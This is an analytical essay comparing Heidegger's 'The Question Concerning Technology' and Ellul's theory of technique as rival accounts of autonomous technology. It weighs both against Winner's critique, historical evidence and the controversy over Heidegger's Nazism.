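# Heidegger and Jacques Ellul on autonomous technology

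## Heidegger's Gestell: technology as a way the world appears

Autonomous technology is the idea that technology follows its own course, outside human control. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner made the phrase a general label for every claim that "technology is somehow out of control by human agency". He found such claims in the work of novelists, physicists and economists, and in the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who offered runaway technology as a partial excuse for the regime's crimes. The label covers theories that have little else in common. Two of the most developed of these theories date from the early 1950s.

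Martin Heidegger (1889–1976) was a German philosopher. His first major book, *Being and Time* (1927), is about what it means for something to be, and his later work turned to history, language and technology. His main text on technology is "The Question Concerning Technology", which he gave as a lecture in 1953 and published in 1954. Jacques Ellul (1912–1994) was a French historian of law, sociologist and lay theologian. His main text, *La Technique*, also came out in 1954, and its English translation, *The Technological Society*, followed in 1964.

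Heidegger and Ellul both rejected the instrumental view, which holds that a technology such as a dam or a radio is a neutral means, and that only the ends it serves can be judged good or bad. The opposing view, substantivism, holds that modern technology itself shapes or displaces human values, whatever people use it for. Ellul located this power in technique, a social process in which efficient methods multiply and crowd out the rest. Heidegger located it in the way things appear to people before anyone decides what to do with them.

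### From means to revealing

In *The Question Concerning Technology and Other Essays*, Heidegger writes that everyone knows two answers to the question of what technology is: it is a means to an end, and it is a human activity. He calls this pair the instrumental definition and concedes that it is "uncannily correct", since it holds for a jet aircraft or a radar station as well as for a weather vane. But he objects that a correct statement can identify something pertinent about a thing and still miss what the thing is. Stopping there is also harmful, he argues, because people who regard technology as neutral have no reason to look further and so are "delivered over to it in the worst possible way".

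Heidegger asks what a means is. A means brings something about, so it is a kind of cause, and philosophers since Aristotle have counted four kinds. For a silver chalice, the four causes are the silver, the shape, the rite it is made for, and the silversmith. Modern readers think of a cause as what produces an effect, so they take the silversmith for the real cause. According to Heidegger, the Greeks held all four jointly responsible for the chalice being there, ready for use. All four let something appear that was not in view before. He calls this bringing-forth (*poiesis*), and he includes in it a blossom's opening as well as the craftsman's work.

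Heidegger argues that making is a kind of revealing, because whatever comes forth comes out of concealment. The Greek word for revealing, *aletheia*, is also the word for truth, and *techne*, the root of "technology", meant knowing as well as craft. He concludes, "Technology is therefore no mere means. Technology is a way of revealing."

Heidegger's account relies heavily on Greek words, and the philology is shaky. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger*, the classicist Paul Friedländer attacked the claim that the Greeks first understood truth as unhiddenness. Both men later softened their positions, and Heidegger conceded that the earliest Greek thinkers had not recognised the significance of their own word. The philosopher Ernst Tugendhat objected that falsehood is the opposite of truth but not of revealing, and Heidegger eventually agreed that "truth"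 was a misleading name for revealing.

The argument about technology can probably survive both concessions, since it needs only the claim that things must already appear as something, such as timber, fuel or holy, before anyone can pick a means to an end. But Tugendhat's objection still limits what Heidegger can criticize. If a way of revealing cannot be false, Heidegger cannot say that modern technology gets the world wrong. He doesn't say this, and he accepts that physicists determine nature correctly. Whatever is wrong with modern technology must therefore be something other than a false view of the world.

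### The river and the airliner

Heidegger argues that modern technology is new because people now demand that nature supply energy they can extract and store. He calls this demand *Herausfordern*, or challenging. An old windmill turns when the wind blows, but it stores no energy. A peasant sows seed and leaves it to the forces of growth. In a mining district, by contrast, the land appears as a deposit. People stockpile the coal so that they can later burn it for heat, which produces the steam that turns a factory's wheels.

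For Heidegger, farming has also become a "mechanized food industry". The aim throughout is "the maximum yield at the minimum expense", which is about as close as he comes to Ellul's preoccupation with efficiency. The earth yields ore, the ore yields uranium, and the uranium yields atomic energy, for destruction or for peaceful use. In Heidegger's account, the choice between those uses comes at the end of the chain and doesn't change how the earth appeared at the start, whereas on the instrumental view that choice is the only thing to judge.

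Heidegger's main example is the hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant makes the river supply water pressure, which turns turbines. The turbines drive machines that generate current, and a network of cables stands ready to send it wherever it is needed. The old wooden bridge that had joined the banks for hundreds of years was built to fit the river. The plant instead makes the river fit it, and as Heidegger writes, "the river is dammed up into the power plant". The Rhine is now a supplier of water power because of what the power station is.

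1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) interprets the contrast as one between the water's energy and values such as its beauty, which the old bridge invites people to contemplate. The reading is natural, but its simplest version fails because Heidegger thinks scenery can be a resource too. He imagines someone protesting that the Rhine is still a river in the landscape, and replies that perhaps it is, but only as something on call for a tour group that the vacation industry has ordered there. He instead contrasts the power works with a poem, Friedrich Hölderlin's hymn "The Rhine".

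Heidegger calls things that show up in this way standing-reserve (*Bestand*), meaning that they count only as stock, ready for some further use. He applies the term even to an airliner on the runway. He agrees that one can describe the airliner as an object, but says it stands there only to ensure that transportation is possible, and for that the whole structure and every part of it must be ready for takeoff. William Lovitt, his translator, explains in a note that the stress falls on orderability and substitutability. The German word for "object", *Gegenstand*, means what stands over against somebody. An airliner that another could replace within the hour fills a place in a schedule and doesn't stand over against anybody.

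Heidegger had already more or less said that tools are defined by their use. In *Being and Time* (1927), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a fountain pen is what it is through its use for writing, which connects it to paper, desk and chair. Even woods appear as timber, and rivers as usable for power. If things already appeared this way in everyday life, usefulness alone cannot be what is wrong with the power plant he discussed in 1953.

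Two differences seem to separate modern technology from the craftsman's use of tools. A pen has served its purpose once somebody has written a letter, whereas engineers unlock, transform, store and distribute energy only for others to switch it "about ever anew". The craftsman's world also left room for other ways of encountering things, which Heidegger thinks the modern way drives out. This second difference must matter more, since plenty of electricity also serves a final purpose, such as lighting a lamp for somebody to read by.

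Heidegger applies the same description to people. He points to talk of "human resources" and of a clinic's supply of patients. A forester who measures felled timber walks the path his grandfather walked, but he now works for a lumber industry that sells cellulose for paper. The paper goes to newspapers and magazines, whose readers then hold the required opinions. Heidegger does not say that human beings become *mere* standing-reserve, because they also do the ordering.

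### An essence that is nothing technological

Heidegger calls this way of revealing *Gestell*, which Lovitt translates as "enframing". In ordinary German, a *Gestell* is a rack or frame, such as a bookrack, or a skeleton. Heidegger connects the word to the verb *stellen*, to set or place, and takes the prefix *Ge-* to mean a gathering together, as in *Gebirg*, a mountain chain. He defines *Gestell* as "that way of revealing which holds sway in the essence of modern technology", and adds that it is not itself technological.

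Heidegger compares the essence of technology to what makes every tree a tree, which is not itself another tree. Pistons, rods and chassis belong to technology, and so does the work of assembling them, but no list of such things would include the way the world appears to the people who build and order them. Machines and the engineer in the drafting room both have their place within Gestell, but it is not a general class with turbines, radio transmitters and cyclotrons as its members.

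Heidegger does not think that machines are autonomous. Hegel had defined the machine as an autonomous tool, but Heidegger answers that, as standing-reserve, it is "completely unautonomous", because it has its standing only from the ordering it belongs to. If Winner's label "autonomous technology" fits Heidegger's view at all, it fits only at the level of Gestell.

Heidegger also argues that Gestell was already present in modern physics before machine technology existed, because physicists had set nature up as a system of forces that they could calculate in advance. He therefore rejects the view that technology is merely applied science, which the dates seem to support, since mathematical physics began in the seventeenth century and machine technology only in the later eighteenth.

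The claim that technology's essence was there before its visible effects is hard to test, because it fits almost any sequence of events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes Richard Rorty's charge that Heidegger's "history of being" is vacuous because he does not validate it by ordinary historical events. The entry answers with Mark Okrent's point that the history of being and ordinary history correlate, although neither reduces to the other, but it concedes that Heidegger gives few indications of how they connect. This answer keeps the theory consistent without identifying what would count against it.

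### Beyond control, but not a fate

Heidegger writes that man "obviously" does the challenging. Without engineers, foresters and airline staff, nothing would ever show up as standing-reserve. But people do not control "unconcealment itself", the way in which things show up at all. An engineer can choose where to dam the Rhine, and a government can cancel the dam, but neither of them decided that the river should appear as a quantity of power.

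Heidegger gives the example of Plato, who did not cause reality to show itself in the light of Ideas but responded to what addressed him. So the revealing does not happen "beyond all human doing", but nor does it happen "exclusively in man, or decisively through man". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way for things to appear prevails only while the alternatives stay out of sight. People are unaware that anything is missing, so they take the prevailing way for plain fact.

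Heidegger rejects fatalism, although this account comes close to it. He calls each way of revealing a "destining" (*Geschick*, from *schicken*, to send), meaning that it starts people on a path, but it is "never a fate that compels". He thinks that pushing on blindly with technology and rebelling helplessly against it as the work of the devil come to the same thing, and he rejects both. Recognising Gestell as *one* way of revealing already loosens its hold, since much of that hold comes from people mistaking it for the only way.

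This is also where he locates the danger. "There is no demonry of technology", he writes, and the threat does not come in the first instance from lethal machines. The threat is that ordering may drive out every other way for things to appear, until people have to take themselves as standing-reserve while they pose as lords of the earth. Against this he quotes Hölderlin's lines that where danger is, the saving power grows also. He looks to art for help, though he says that no one can tell whether art will manage it. (He was speaking in a lecture series called "The Arts in the Technological Age".)

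Heidegger offers a narrow freedom, the freedom to notice. He says outright that human activity can never directly counter the danger, though reflection can prepare for something that would. Winner later objected that this is passive. Heidegger also doesn't say whether the dam should be built.

### The will to mastery, and releasement

On the instrumental view, technology is a means, so the remedy for technological trouble is for people to master it properly. Heidegger remarks that this will to mastery becomes "all the more urgent the more technology threatens to slip ...". In the essay, he treats that urgency as a symptom of the instrumental view itself.

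For Heidegger, regulating and securing are the chief characteristics of how modern technology reveals things. Trying to master technology means trying to regulate and secure technology itself, so the attempt is another instance of Gestell. The Spanish philosopher Antonio Diéguez Lucena (2009), in *Thinking About Technology, but… in Ortega’s or in Heidegger’s Style?*, ties this to what Heidegger, following Nietzsche, called the "will to will", a will directed only at extending its own power. Heidegger (1977), in *The Turning*, a companion lecture, adds that the illusion of mastery conceals Gestell, since it keeps seeming "as though technology were a means in the hands of man".

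None of this shows that control must fail, and Heidegger expected much of it to succeed. Operators may control every reactor even though nobody directs technology as a whole. In his "Memorial Address" of 30 October 1955, published in *Discourse on Thinking*, Heidegger predicted that engineers would tame atomic energy. But he also said that technical advance "will move faster and faster and can never be stopped", and that no commission of statesmen, scientists and technicians can "brake or direct" the history of the atomic age.

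Heidegger sounds most like a theorist of runaway technology in these lines, and Winner quotes some of them early in his book. But Winner uses an ellipsis in place of Heidegger's reason for saying that the forces of technology have outgrown human will, "since man has not made them". With those words restored, the claim is that people never controlled these forces, rather than that they built something and then lost control of it.

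"Can never be stopped" is partly compatible with "never a fate that compels", because Heidegger thinks the advance of technology is unstoppable but leaves open what attitude people take to it. He says people would be defenceless victims only if they gave up meditative thinking, which contemplates the meaning of things, and kept only calculative thinking, which plans and reckons and "races from one prospect to the next".

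But the sentence about commissions is an ordinary claim about what institutions can do, and Heidegger supports it only by asserting that man did not make these forces. His account of revealing doesn't imply it, because people might be unable to choose how the world appears to them and still be able to ban a particular machine.

Heidegger recommends releasement (*Gelassenheit*), a word that German mystics such as Meister Eckhart had used for letting the world go and giving oneself to God. Applied to technology, it means saying yes and no at once. People keep using technical devices, which they cannot do without, but deny them "the right to dominate us". He thinks it would be foolish to attack technology blindly. He pairs releasement with "openness to the mystery", a readiness for a meaning in technology that nobody invented and that stays hidden. He argues that even if the danger of a third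 world war were removed, a far greater danger would remain, namely that calculative thinking might become the only kind anyone practises. He admits that this is a strange assertion.

Heidegger had become gloomier by 1966, when he said in an interview with the magazine *Der Spiegel*, "Only a god can save us." The interview was not published until 1976, after his death. Diéguez Lucena takes the remark as the loss of an already vague hope, but warns against reading it literally. The god may stand for a new and radically different understanding of being.

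### Heidegger's Nazism

In the same interview, Heidegger still maintained that National Socialism "did indeed go in the direction" of an adequate relationship to the essence of technology. He had joined the Nazi party on 1 May 1933, shortly after becoming rector of Freiburg University. He gave up the rectorship after a year but remained a party member until the regime fell.

Scholars disagree sharply about what this means for the philosophy, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the extremes. Julian Young holds that the philosophy has no essential connection to Nazism and that a liberal democrat can accept any of it. Emmanuel Faye argues that none of the work can be separated from the politics and that it is not philosophy at all. The entry rejects Faye's conclusion because so much later research has drawn on Heidegger. It also insists that readers ask whether his nationalism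 and racism distorted the critique of technology, which grew out of those years.

In *Martin Heidegger's Anti-Semitism*, the media scholar Christian Fuchs directs the charge of anti-Semitism at the technology essay in particular. He cites the *Black Notebooks*, private philosophical notes from 1931 to 1941 that appeared in 2014, in which Heidegger tended to treat calculating reason as Jewish. Fuchs argues that this anti-Semitism is the missing foundation of the later critique of technology, and he wants scholars of media and technology to abandon Heidegger. He also discusses a notorious phrase from a 1935 lecture, the "inner truth and greatness" of the Nazi movement. Heidegger published the phrase in 1953, the year of the technology lecture, with a parenthetical remark about the encounter between global technology and modern man. An editor of his collected works suspects that he added the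 remark for publication.

Faye's verdict seems too sweeping and Young's too lenient. An argument can be sound whatever drew its author to it, and Heidegger's account of the power plant and the airliner doesn't depend on any belief about Jews or Germans. His picture of the older world is more suspect. He faults the modern world by comparison with the peasant's field, the old bridge and, in the "Memorial Address", rootedness in native soil. The encyclopedia's author finds his critique of technology reminiscent of the Nazi glorification of rural German life. A reader can accept the description of standing-reserve and still doubt that the earlier world was as Heidegger describes it.

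## Ellul's technique: how methods multiply and choose among themselves

Heidegger's Gestell is a way things appear to people, whereas Ellul's theory starts from what people do. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul defines technique as "the totality of methods rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency", at a given stage of development, in every field of human activity. A method belongs to technique if people worked it out by reasoning and keep it because no other known method gets better results. Machines are the most obvious examples, but much of technique involves no machines.

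Administration is one such case. In *The Technological System*, a sequel first published in French in 1977, Ellul (1980) describes the ideal bureaucracy as one that runs like an engine, with offices as components and officials as parts. A ministry that rearranges its offices so that the same staff can settle more pension claims has introduced a new technique without buying any equipment. Ellul also discusses a 1970 French book on how to invent things, which recommends a playful atmosphere, the company of non-experts, and the forced pairing of two unrelated ideas. He takes the book as evidence that even intuition has become a procedure.

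(The translator of the later book used "technology" for the French word that the translator of the earlier one had rendered as "technique". Ellul means the same thing in both.)

Ellul ascribes seven features to modern technique. It is rational, and it is artificial, in that it replaces the natural world with a manufactured one. Its parts are so closely connected that nobody can keep the good ones and discard the bad, a feature he calls monism. It is universal, since it spreads to every country and every activity. The other three are automatism, self-augmentation and autonomy, and he bases his claim that technology is out of control mainly on these.

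### Automatism of technical choice

In *The Technological Society*, Ellul argues that when engineers have compared two methods and one plainly does the job better, nobody chooses between them, any more than anybody chooses whether four is greater than three. A person still signs the order, but the signature only records the result of the comparison. Ellul calls this the automatism of technical choice.

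Container shipping is one of Ellul's better examples. He pointed to container ships in 1950, when there were only a few. Once their speed and ease of handling were clear, harbours everywhere had to rebuild to accommodate them. The 1968 terminal at Port Elizabeth needed twenty-one hectares for machines and buildings, and another eight to store the containers. A harbour authority could presumably have refused to build one, but it would have lost the traffic.

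His example from television works less well. France adopted a standard of 819 lines in 1947 but later had to switch to the common standard of 625 lines to get colour, whatever the owners of old sets wanted. But 819 lines give a finer picture than 625, and the advantage of the common standard was compatibility. So efficiency isn't a single quantity that people can compare as they compare four and three. Somebody has to decide whether sharpness, cost or compatibility matters most before automatism can take over.

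By 1977 Ellul had softened the claim. He now held that several technical possibilities always exist at the start, and that automatism is the sifting that follows. The United States chose enriched uranium for its reactors, while France and Britain chose natural uranium because they wanted plutonium for a bomb. He writes that after a lot of testing and spending, they all had to acknowledge that enriched uranium was the only usable formula for producing electricity. This is false, since Canada has generated electricity for decades from natural uranium in heavy-water reactors. In this case the sifting left more than one usable design, and political aims had helped to decide which designs engineers developed at all.

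Ellul still calls "anything that can be done must be done" the fundamental law of automatism, but he admits on the same pages that the United States gave up its supersonic passenger plane. He treats such cases as very rare, so the law amounts to a strong tendency, which is probably enough for his theory.

### Self-augmentation

While automatism concerns the choice among existing methods, self-augmentation is Ellul's term for how new ones arise through combination. The internal combustion engine made possible the car, the submarine and other devices, each of which could be combined with others in turn. Ellul even says that nobody invented the car, the radio or television, because the parts were already on the market and only had to be put together.

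From this Ellul derives a "law" that technical progress tends to be geometric rather than arithmetic. He doesn't measure anything, but simple counting shows why growth might speed up. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and twenty can form 190, so doubling the number of techniques roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs. Most pairs are useless, and the useful ones may get harder to find, so the count makes acceleration plausible but doesn't establish a rate.

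Ellul applies the law only to techniques taken as a whole. Any single technique may run into a barrier and stop. Progress then resumes when people in another field, perhaps an apparently unrelated one, develop a material or procedure that gets around the barrier. Examples of stalled technologies therefore don't count against the theory, and only a slowdown across nearly every field would.

In the later book, Ellul gives much more weight to another source of growth, the problems that techniques cause. Insects adapt to pesticides, so farmers cannot simply go back to doing without them. New high-yield varieties of rice and wheat need chemical fertilizer. Improved packaging produces more garbage, which requires incinerators. Scrapped cars require crushing plants, such as one at Athis-Mons in France that could handle 75,000 tons a year, and then an administration to organise the collection of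 the cars. At each step only a further technique seems to help. Professions have a similar effect, since road-builders and their equipment are still there after a country has enough roads, and they continue to build more.

Ellul insists that people do all the work of "self-augmentation", but he thinks they are interchangeable. Progress comes from thousands of small improvements, and any average student or diligent professional with the right training can supply one. Ellul compares the result to a market, which nobody sets out to create but which arises from many separate offers and demands and then has laws of its own. In the same way, each technician solves a precise local problem, and nobody decides on the growth of the whole.

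Winner reduces the mechanism to three conditions:

- people everywhere are willing to seek out and use technical innovations;
- every technical field has an organised social system for producing them;
- there are existing techniques to combine and modify.

If all three hold, technique expands rapidly. On this reading, as Winner says, self-augmentation is far from mysterious, because it reflects the work of thousands of people "supported by some of our most cherished beliefs". Existing techniques are hard to abolish and research institutions are hard to dismantle, but the process could still fail, because the willingness to adopt whatever those institutions produce is an attitude that people could in principle lose.

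### Bell, Gray and the physicists after Hiroshima

Several inventors often reach the same invention at about the same time, which Ellul cites as evidence that inventors are interchangeable. Winner adds that the American anthropologist A. L. Kroeber found that two or more people had independently arrived at the telegraph, the telephone, photography and the periodic law of the elements. In 1876, either Alexander Graham Bell or Elisha Gray could have become the inventor of the telephone, and although it mattered enormously to them which one did, it hardly mattered to society. Kroeber thought that if both had failed, someone else would have succeeded within a year or two.

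Kroeber's evidence is good, but it supports less than Ellul claims. Ellul writes that "the preceding technical situation alone is determinative", and he expressly rules out economic conditions, social conditions and education. Kroeber held that inventions are *culturally* determined, and a culture includes all of those. Bell and Gray drew on the same stock of electrical devices, but they also shared a patent system and a country full of telegraph companies, so their near-tie cannot show which of these mattered. A list of completed inventions also cannot show how many equally feasible ones nobody pursued.

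Winner's deeper worry is that Ellul and Kroeber may have assumed from the start that individuals are insignificant, though they present this as a finding. Ellul followed the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who taught that researchers should seek the cause of a social fact in earlier social facts, and never in individual minds. Researchers who follow this rule will not find that anyone's decision made a difference, because the rule excludes individual decisions as causes. But Ellul considered the rule more than a convenience, since he believed in "a collective reality, which is independent of the individuals".

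So Winner looks for independent evidence, reasoning that if the necessity is real, some of the people caught up in it should have noticed. His main witness is the German physicist Werner Heisenberg, who was in Allied captivity with several colleagues when they heard about Hiroshima. Otto Hahn, who had discovered uranium fission, was so shaken that the others feared he might harm himself. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker asked whether they all shared in Hahn's guilt. Heisenberg answered that "guilt" was the wrong word, because the individual is replaceable. Poincaré or Lorentz might have found relativity if Einstein had not, and without Hahn, "perhaps Fermi or Joliot would have hit upon" fission "a few years later". Heisenberg said the worst thing was that it had all been so unavoidable.

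This is moving, but it is rather weak evidence. Heisenberg reconstructed the conversation from memory, and physicists whose field had just produced the bomb had an obvious motive to believe that nobody could have prevented it. His own example also weakens his case. Hahn made his discovery at the end of 1938, and a delay of a few years would probably have meant no atomic bomb in August 1945. An invention can be close to inevitable in the long run even if its date is an accident, and a great many lives may depend on that date.

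Winner also quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1947 that he and his colleagues in cybernetics, the study of control and communication, could not suppress what they had started. Suppression would only leave its development to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". Unlike Ellul, Wiener explains the continued work by what rivals would do. Rivalry can push people forward even when techniques do not combine especially fast. A binding agreement among rivals would ease Wiener's dilemma, but on Ellul's account it would also have to overcome the general enthusiasm for innovation.

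### Winner's other objections, and his defence

Winner thinks Ellul gets several facts wrong. Ellul treats science and technique as identical, but science is a way of knowing, technology is a kind of practice, and the two still operate largely separately. Ellul also describes discovery as a smooth, rational accumulation of results, whereas historians of science had by then described periods of turmoil and radical changes of direction. And he merges invention with adoption, although making a discovery in a laboratory is different from putting it to work in the world.

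*The Technological System* came out in French in the same year as Winner's book, so it is not a reply, but Ellul had already changed his view on one of these points. He now says that innovation seldom comes from calculation and usually proceeds by trial and error. Technicians try anything, and among thousands of errors something lasting turns up. Ellul gives up the tidy picture of discovery but keeps the conclusion, because enough people trying things at random will also produce a steady flow of novelties that no one planned.

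Ellul hardly changed his position on invention and adoption. He acknowledges that other writers separate invention, innovation and diffusion, but he agrees with the American theorist Donald Schon that invention and innovation are parts of one continuous process. Winner's objection seems to deserve a fuller answer. The American supersonic airliner failed after it was designed but before it entered service, the stage at which governments, customers and protesters have most of their influence. If adoption is a separate step, then even a perfectly self-augmenting supply of inventions does not determine which ones people will adopt.

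Winner nonetheless defends Ellul against most of his critics. They often accuse Ellul of denying that anyone makes choices, when he says only that particular choices are insignificant beside the growth of the whole. Ellul could agree that United States science policy funds some research and underfunds the rest. Winner calls much of the criticism "small potatoes quibbling" about method, and admires Ellul for risking a complete and uncompromising answer to what technology as a whole is doing. He also notes that Ellul's conclusion about exponential growth is not unusual, since Schon reached it too.

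The defence works for the mistakes about science and smooth accumulation, which have little effect on Ellul's conclusion, but not for adoption. His claim is about a society that technique has transformed, and inventions that stay in the laboratory don't transform society.

### Autonomy

When Ellul calls technique autonomous, he means that nothing outside technique directs it. In *The Technological Society* he argues separately that economics and politics, morality, and human decision in general do not direct it.

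Ellul rejects the usual view that firms develop technology for profit and states develop it for power. Socialist countries, he argues, use the same technology and threaten mankind just as much, so the profit motive cannot be the cause. He thinks that appeals to national defence are later justifications for what people were going to do anyway. Government funding seems harder for him to explain. Research and development rose from 2.4 per cent of the American federal budget in 1948 to 12.6 per cent in 1965, but funding stagnated and declined from about 1966, which strongly suggests that politicians controlled the growth of research. Ellul answers that research merely shifted towards pollution and similar problems, and that when growth halts in one domain it resumes, after a delay, in another.

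This answer is too convenient, because it lets Ellul count falling budgets as well as rising ones as confirmation of his theory, provided that research later picks up somewhere. He sets no limit on the delay, so it is hard to think of a budget that would count against the theory.

Ellul is more persuasive about morality. He thinks people in a technical society judge a method by whether it works, and don't count a moral objection as a reason against one that does. Winner cites J. Robert Oppenheimer, who told a security board in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb programme of 1949 had made little technical sense, so one could still argue that the country shouldn't want the bomb even if it could have it. By 1951 the design had changed but the moral considerations were the same, and Oppenheimer said the new programme was "technically so sweet" that the argument was over and the only problem left was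 what to do with the bombs.

Winner also cites the molecular biologists who suspended some of their research on DNA in 1974 and 1975. The moratorium was the first of its kind in memory, and he calls its brevity predictable. The evidence is more mixed than he allows, because the Asilomar conference that ended the pause also recommended containment measures matched to the risk of each experiment. The biologists resumed the research, as Ellul would expect, but moral worries changed how they did it.

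Autonomy from human decision is the most sweeping of the three claims. In *The Technological Society*, Ellul compares the human being to a coin-like slug in a slot machine, because the slug starts the operation without taking part in it. In the later book, he grants that people make decisions but argues that technique has already shaped the person who decides, and that the available options are all technical.

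Yet Ellul considered this necessity conditional. Winner reports that he told his American readers things would go as he described only "if man does not pull himself together and assert himself". He also allowed that some other unpredictable event might intervene. People could interrupt the process, but Ellul saw no sign that they were doing so, and in the meantime it runs much as if it were a chain of cause and effect. The New Atlantis' *Confronting the Technological Society* goes further and calls it "unjust and superficial" to treat him as a doomsayer, since his other writings carry a message of freedom and hope.

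The proviso saves Ellul from fatalism, but it conflicts with some of his stronger statements. In the later book he writes that people could not change the outcome of technical choices even if they wanted to, which does not fit the proviso. Elsewhere in the book he says something that does fit it, that challenging the process would take "a peak of collective spiritual independence", which gets less likely as technique advances. Perhaps the fairest reading is that one person's refusal achieves nothing but a refusal by nearly everyone might. Ellul says little, though, about how people would get from individual refusal to a collective one.

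### Computers and the technological system

The main change in the later book is that technique has become a system. Ellul says he could not have spoken of one twenty-five years earlier. Technique was then growing anarchically in every field, and people could connect the fields only from outside, by setting up institutions and procedures. Computers made it possible for the separate networks to adjust to one another continuously by exchanging information. His clearest example is air traffic, where every aircraft has to stay in constant contact with many control centres. He compares the computers, taken together, to a nervous system, but warns readers not to push the comparison further. In 1977 he thought the system was still incomplete.

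Ellul dismissed the idea that computers would replace human beings or rebel against them. He wrote that chess-playing machines were "still in the realm of fancy" and that the computer had not advanced mathematics "by even one jot". Computers have since played chess and advanced mathematics, but this does not refute his theory, which never depended on how clever a computer could be. The loss of control he describes comes from the connections among thousands of technical operations, which are too many and too fast for any person or committee to coordinate.

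Ellul expects computers to strengthen centralisation. He thinks privacy laws are useless against it, because the state that would enforce them is also the most likely to misuse the files. Other writers at the time held that the computer could serve dictatorship or democracy, depending on whether everyone had access to the data banks. Ellul calls this a utopia that reassures people while computers are being installed.

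But the reasons he gives are hard to reconcile with technique's autonomy from politics. Ellul says the computer could have helped individuals if it had appeared "in a desert at point zero of a society". Instead it appeared when political systems were centralising everywhere and a class of technicians held power, and these are political causes. Ellul can reply that centralised administration is itself a technique, and by his definition it is. But that definition is so wide that he can redescribe almost any political cause of technical change as a technical one. His claim that politics doesn't direct technique is then true largely because of how he defines "technique".

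## Where Heidegger and Ellul agree and where they part

Heidegger and Ellul both deny that technology is a neutral means, and both think it includes far more than machines, so for both of them, using particular machines with better intentions is not enough. Neither man condemns tools as such. Flipo (2014) points out in *Heidegger et les critiques de la technique* that Heidegger had made the use of things as tools a basic feature of human existence, and that Ellul considered the technological system a recent invention.

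Both men also see a break between older and modern technology. Mitcham (2024), in *La Technique/Technology*, calls Heidegger's break ontological, because it concerns what things are for people at all, and Ellul's ordinary and experiential. According to Ellul, craftsmen had always looked for more efficient ways to chip flint or forge iron, but tentatively and largely without reflection, whereas modern people examine such methods consciously and improve them by reasoning.

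Ellul rejected philosophy as a way to approach technology, but he borrowed one of Heidegger's terms, according to Lin's *Countering the Technological Era with Worship* (2023). In a book on prayer, Ellul used *Dasein*, Heidegger's word for the kind of being that humans have, to describe prayer as a way of living in the world, not only an act of communication.

### What is out of control

Suppose a state electricity company wants to dam a river and flood a valley with a village in it. On Heidegger's view, the company controls the dam but not how the river appears to everyone involved, which is already as a quantity of something. An economist may oppose the dam because tourism would earn more than electricity, and the two sides will then argue over what the valley should yield. Heidegger's account is most convincing here, because it explains why people who disagree about nearly everything else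 can share an assumption that none of them chose, and why replacing the company's directors wouldn't remove it.

Ellul would look at how the decision to build the dam came about. Turbines and cement works already exist, the grid needs more power on winter evenings, and the ministry employs hydraulic engineers to find sites. Each engineer solves a sensible local problem, and the dam goes ahead even if half of them love the valley. In *In and Out of Control*, the philosopher David Roden calls this account naturalistic, because it explains the displacement of other values by ordinary facts about societies. He contrasts it with Heidegger's, which is transcendental, meaning it concerns the conditions under which anything can appear to people at all.

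Ellul's readers disagree about how literally to take his talk of technique as an agent. Flipo holds that technique's autonomy has no cause outside humanity and results from the conduct of people who worship technique. Nordenhoug (2024) warns against translating Ellul too quickly back into language about human conduct. On Nordenhoug's reading, Ellul deliberately uses "it" with verbs that people normally use with "we", as in "we decide" or "we progress", to make readers recognise that what they call "we" has become an "it". Nordenhoug is probably right about Ellul's intention, but Flipo's version is easier to defend, since people carry out every step towards building the dam.

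The two accounts of the dam are compatible, but Heidegger and Ellul disagree about when and how the modern technical outlook arose. Heidegger thinks that nature already appeared as a calculable system of forces before machine technology existed. In Ellul's view, the outlook arose in the eighteenth century, for reasons that historians can investigate.

### What would count as evidence

Ellul's history begins with restraint. He claims that the ideals of ancient Greece and medieval Christianity held technique back, and that medieval Christians asked of every change in production, "Is it righteous?" The restraints gave way in the middle and late eighteenth century, when several conditions came together:

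- a long accumulation of inventions that people could now combine;
- a growing population with growing needs;
- an economy both stable and flexible enough to absorb new methods;
- the collapse of religious taboos and of groups such as guilds and peasant communes, which left people as separate individuals;
- a "clear technical intention", as people began to look for the usefulness of technique in every area of life.

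None of these would have been enough alone, he says.

Winner finds this story partly wrong. He agrees that Greek and Christian ideals did little to encourage innovation, but he doubts that they were strong enough to stop it. Plato complained in the *Gorgias* that Athenian statesmen had filled the city with harbours, docks and walls, which suggests that the ideals were already failing to restrain such projects. Innovation was actually suppressed by more ordinary authorities, such as the council of Nuremberg, which in 1578 destroyed a lathe because its maker, Hans Spaichl, had arranged to sell it to a goldsmith. Winner also finds Ellul's treatment of the eighteenth century superficial, and thinks Ellul exaggerates when he explains modern war and totalitarianism mainly by technique.

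These errors damage Ellul's history, but they also show that its claims are specific enough to be proved wrong. Claims about the dam can also be checked, since the ministry's files could show whether officials seriously considered leaving the river alone and whether any objection from the village changed the plans.

Historical records could not settle Heidegger's claim, and he has a respectable reason for saying so. A historian who compares Athenian docks, a Nuremberg lathe and a hydroelectric dam as three cases of technical innovation has already assumed a common standard for comparing them. Heidegger thinks that this standard is itself part of the modern way of seeing things. Mitcham explains that any such way of seeing also hides something, much as attending to a speaker keeps a listener from noticing the rest of the room. Every history of technology needs some prior idea of what technology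 is, and studying more events won't supply one.

Heidegger also makes a historical claim that can be checked against evidence, that people once understood rivers differently. Domesday Book, the survey of England that William I ordered in 1085, lists thousands of watermills, often with their yearly rents. Some people evidently already regarded those streams as sources of income. Heidegger could answer that a mill stores no energy and that charging rent for it did not change the stream. He may be right, but he would have to defend that answer as a historian would, with evidence about mills and rents.

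### What people lose

Suppose the company treats the villagers generously, and they vote for the dam and move into better houses. Heidegger can still describe a loss, because in time everyone may see the river only as a water level and a supply of power. Nobody has to suffer from this or even notice it. This gives his account an advantage over any theory that measures harm by complaints, since people cannot complain about losing a way of seeing that they have forgotten.

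Ellul is more concerned than Heidegger with the villagers' freedom and the values they bring to the decision. They may see the river exactly as their grandparents did, but the ministry gives their reasons no weight and counts a graveyard as a relocation cost. *How Tech Despair Can Set You Free*, in The New Atlantis, describes Ellul's complaint that people no longer ask why they should do something, only how to do it more efficiently. Nikoletos (2024) compares Ellul with the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and finds that both worried about human autonomy and self-determination.

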